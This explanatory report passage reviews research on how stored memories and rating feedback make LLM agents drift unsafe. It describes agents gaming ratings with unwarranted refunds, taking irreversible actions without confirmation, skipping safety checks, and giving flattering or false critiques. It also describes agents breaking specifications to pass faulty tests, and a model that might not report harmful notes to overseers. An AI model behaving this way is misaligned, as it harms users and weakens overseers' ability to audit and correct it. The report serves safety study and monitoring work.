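They also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, an action had earned good ratings, but the next case called for a different one. One medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people, so it suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or their employers in more than 60% of cases on average, but never did so without the histories.

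In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, a service agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is closer to a new aim than copying a trading pattern is, because the agent had linked an action to its result and applied that link to new customers. But the harness had presented ratings as the measure of success, so the agent may have been pursuing the goal it seemed to have been given. The test followed one scenario and used only ten questions at each check.

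In separate experiments by Shao and colleagues, models that updated their own weights gradually became less safe. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions before its self-training carried them out afterwards, a change that no note in its context could explain. Updates can therefore remove a learned restraint, but this result doesn't show that the agent gained a new goal.

### How a request becomes a standing goal

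In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent saves a user's request about one particular job and reads it in a later session. Their agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do list. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it there was no need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a much more serious task, such as a large payment, where a check would have revealed a problem.

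They ran similar tests with users who had asked for kindness or for tougher criticism, and with agents that had properly updated an outdated software test:

| Earlier session | Model | Later behaviour | Without memory | With the agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User waived confirmation for a chore | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Took an irreversible action in a coding task without asking | Under 1% | 81% |
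| User asked for kindness after bad news | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preferred the user's weaker poem | 21% | 55% |
| User complained of feedback that missed errors | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claimed to find flaws in sound arguments | About 1% | 60% |
| Agent repaired an outdated test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Broke the specification to pass a faulty test | 29% | 74% |

Sonnet 4.6 also acted without asking in 79% of everyday-life tasks, even though it had written all its notes during coding tasks. But the harness loaded the relevant note every time, and the researchers chose tasks where that note shouldn't apply, so the percentages don't show how often such failures happen in normal use.

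Part of the damage came from how agents wrote their notes. An agent that literally follows the note "don't ask for confirmation during clean-ups" will still ask before making a payment. If the note is just "don't ask for confirmation", the agent won't ask in either case. Reviewers rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But agents also overgeneralised from full transcripts. With transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, usually fewer than with notes.

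In one version, the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the notes recorded this as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to the original job. Agents with these notes also skipped safety checks. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to showing a new lasting aim, because one saved sentence changed an agent's priorities in unrelated sessions. The agent still treated the goal as the user's wish, though, and there is no sign that it would have kept the goal without the note.

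Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect with stored personality traits. Notes that a user was impatient or careful with money led agents to choose worse tool settings when the trait was irrelevant. Across eight models, this happened at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes.

### Whether more memory means more risk

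A rise in failures over time doesn't prove that memory causes them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an assistant with memory process 1,867 emails from the period before the energy company Enron collapsed. Violations accumulated as it worked through the mailbox, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the later emails were more sensitive.

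Researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different points and asked every copy the same questions. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the agent had answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from a stored item. By this measure, violations tended to increase as memory grew. Changing the order of the experiences made little difference, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than the order in which it was added.

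Most of these failures were leaks and mistakes. In one, an assistant that had seen severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 promised a third employee £20,000. It applied stored information where it didn't belong, and nothing suggests it was pursuing a different goal.

Feedback may cause an agent's unsafe behaviour to increase over time when it would otherwise stay stable. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave agents misleading memories and measured how often they behaved unsafely over three rounds. The average rates showed no clear trend (75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%), but when users also gave biased feedback, they rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. The refund agent of Shao and colleagues fits this pattern because its behaviour changed after a reward, not simply after more conversations.

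### What people can inspect and undo

The same experiments give strong grounds for reassurance, because the changes depended on text in the agent's context, except where researchers updated the weights. A developer can therefore get last month's agent back by restoring last month's files and keeping the weights fixed. Redwood Research accepts that developers can almost always do this, even in its own scenario.

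Readable notes also allow smaller repairs. Someone who finds "prioritize speed" can add "during the March clean-up" and keep everything else the agent has learned. Researchers are building tools to find such notes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained a monitor that checks what the agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the violations in one test and 98.4% in another, though these figures don't include false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, and after something has gone wrong, *MemAudit* (2026) looks for the memories responsible.

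Memory can stabilise good behaviour for the same reason it can spread bad behaviour. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a record produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued from its own, although the differences usually weren't statistically significant. A file that clearly restates the agent's goal at the start of every session might work like the stronger prompts that Arike and colleagues tested. Better models may also be less easily influenced by what is in memory. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected by the test-repair notes that led Opus 4.8 to cheat more often.

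But someone who reads a note may not be able to predict how it will affect the agent. Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how far a note overreached didn't consistently predict unsafe actions, so a reviewer might approve a harmful note and correct a harmless one. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some summaries of hostile conversations passed an automatic check for toxic language, yet agents that read them gave more hostile replies than agents with neutral summaries. Developers therefore have to read an agent's notes and also test how it behaves with them.

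Nobody can remove a single bad lesson from OpenAI's encrypted items or a model's weights, but a developer can restore an earlier version. Retraining a model to correct it is less reliable. Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a self-trained model that had become less safe. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

An agent's memory can be too long for a person to check even when all of it is readable. At 300 tokens a minute, one person would need almost 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to read the 50 million tokens in one of Anthropic's full memory stores. Another model could read it much faster, but Redwood Research points out that a model that agrees with a harmful idea in the notes may not report it. *MemAudit* warns that automatic removal may also delete useful memories.

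When a developer restores an old version, the agent loses everything useful it has learned since. The developer also has to know which version to restore. Shao and colleagues could trace their service agent's collapse to one refund because they had logs and had tested it every ten rounds. Someone who noticed the problem six months later would find it harder to choose the right version.

### Testing an agent before it has its memories

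An agent with persistent memory reaches users with the same weights the developer tested, but its state soon differs from any state the developer tested. A tester who examined the service agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

Developers can fill a test agent's memory with artificial experience, but Redwood Research doubts that this would reproduce a real deployment. A real memory builds up over many sessions, and in each one the agent decides what to keep based partly on what it kept before. An artificial memory can be just as large without having built up this way.

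A small test can easily miss a rare event that happens many times in a large deployment. Suppose one session in 100,000 writes a note that later sessions adopt as a goal. A test of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including such a session, while a deployment of ten million sessions would include about 100. If the notes then spread, many more sessions would be affected.

Developers can instead keep testing after release. The method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues suits this well, since a developer can copy an agent's memory every week, ask the agent the same questions with each copy and compare the answers with those of an agent that has no memory. Testing thousands of agents with separate memories would be expensive, and a weekly test can miss a change that takes effect within a day. The next weekly test can catch the service agent's new habit, but the developer can't use these tests to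 predict which refund will start it.
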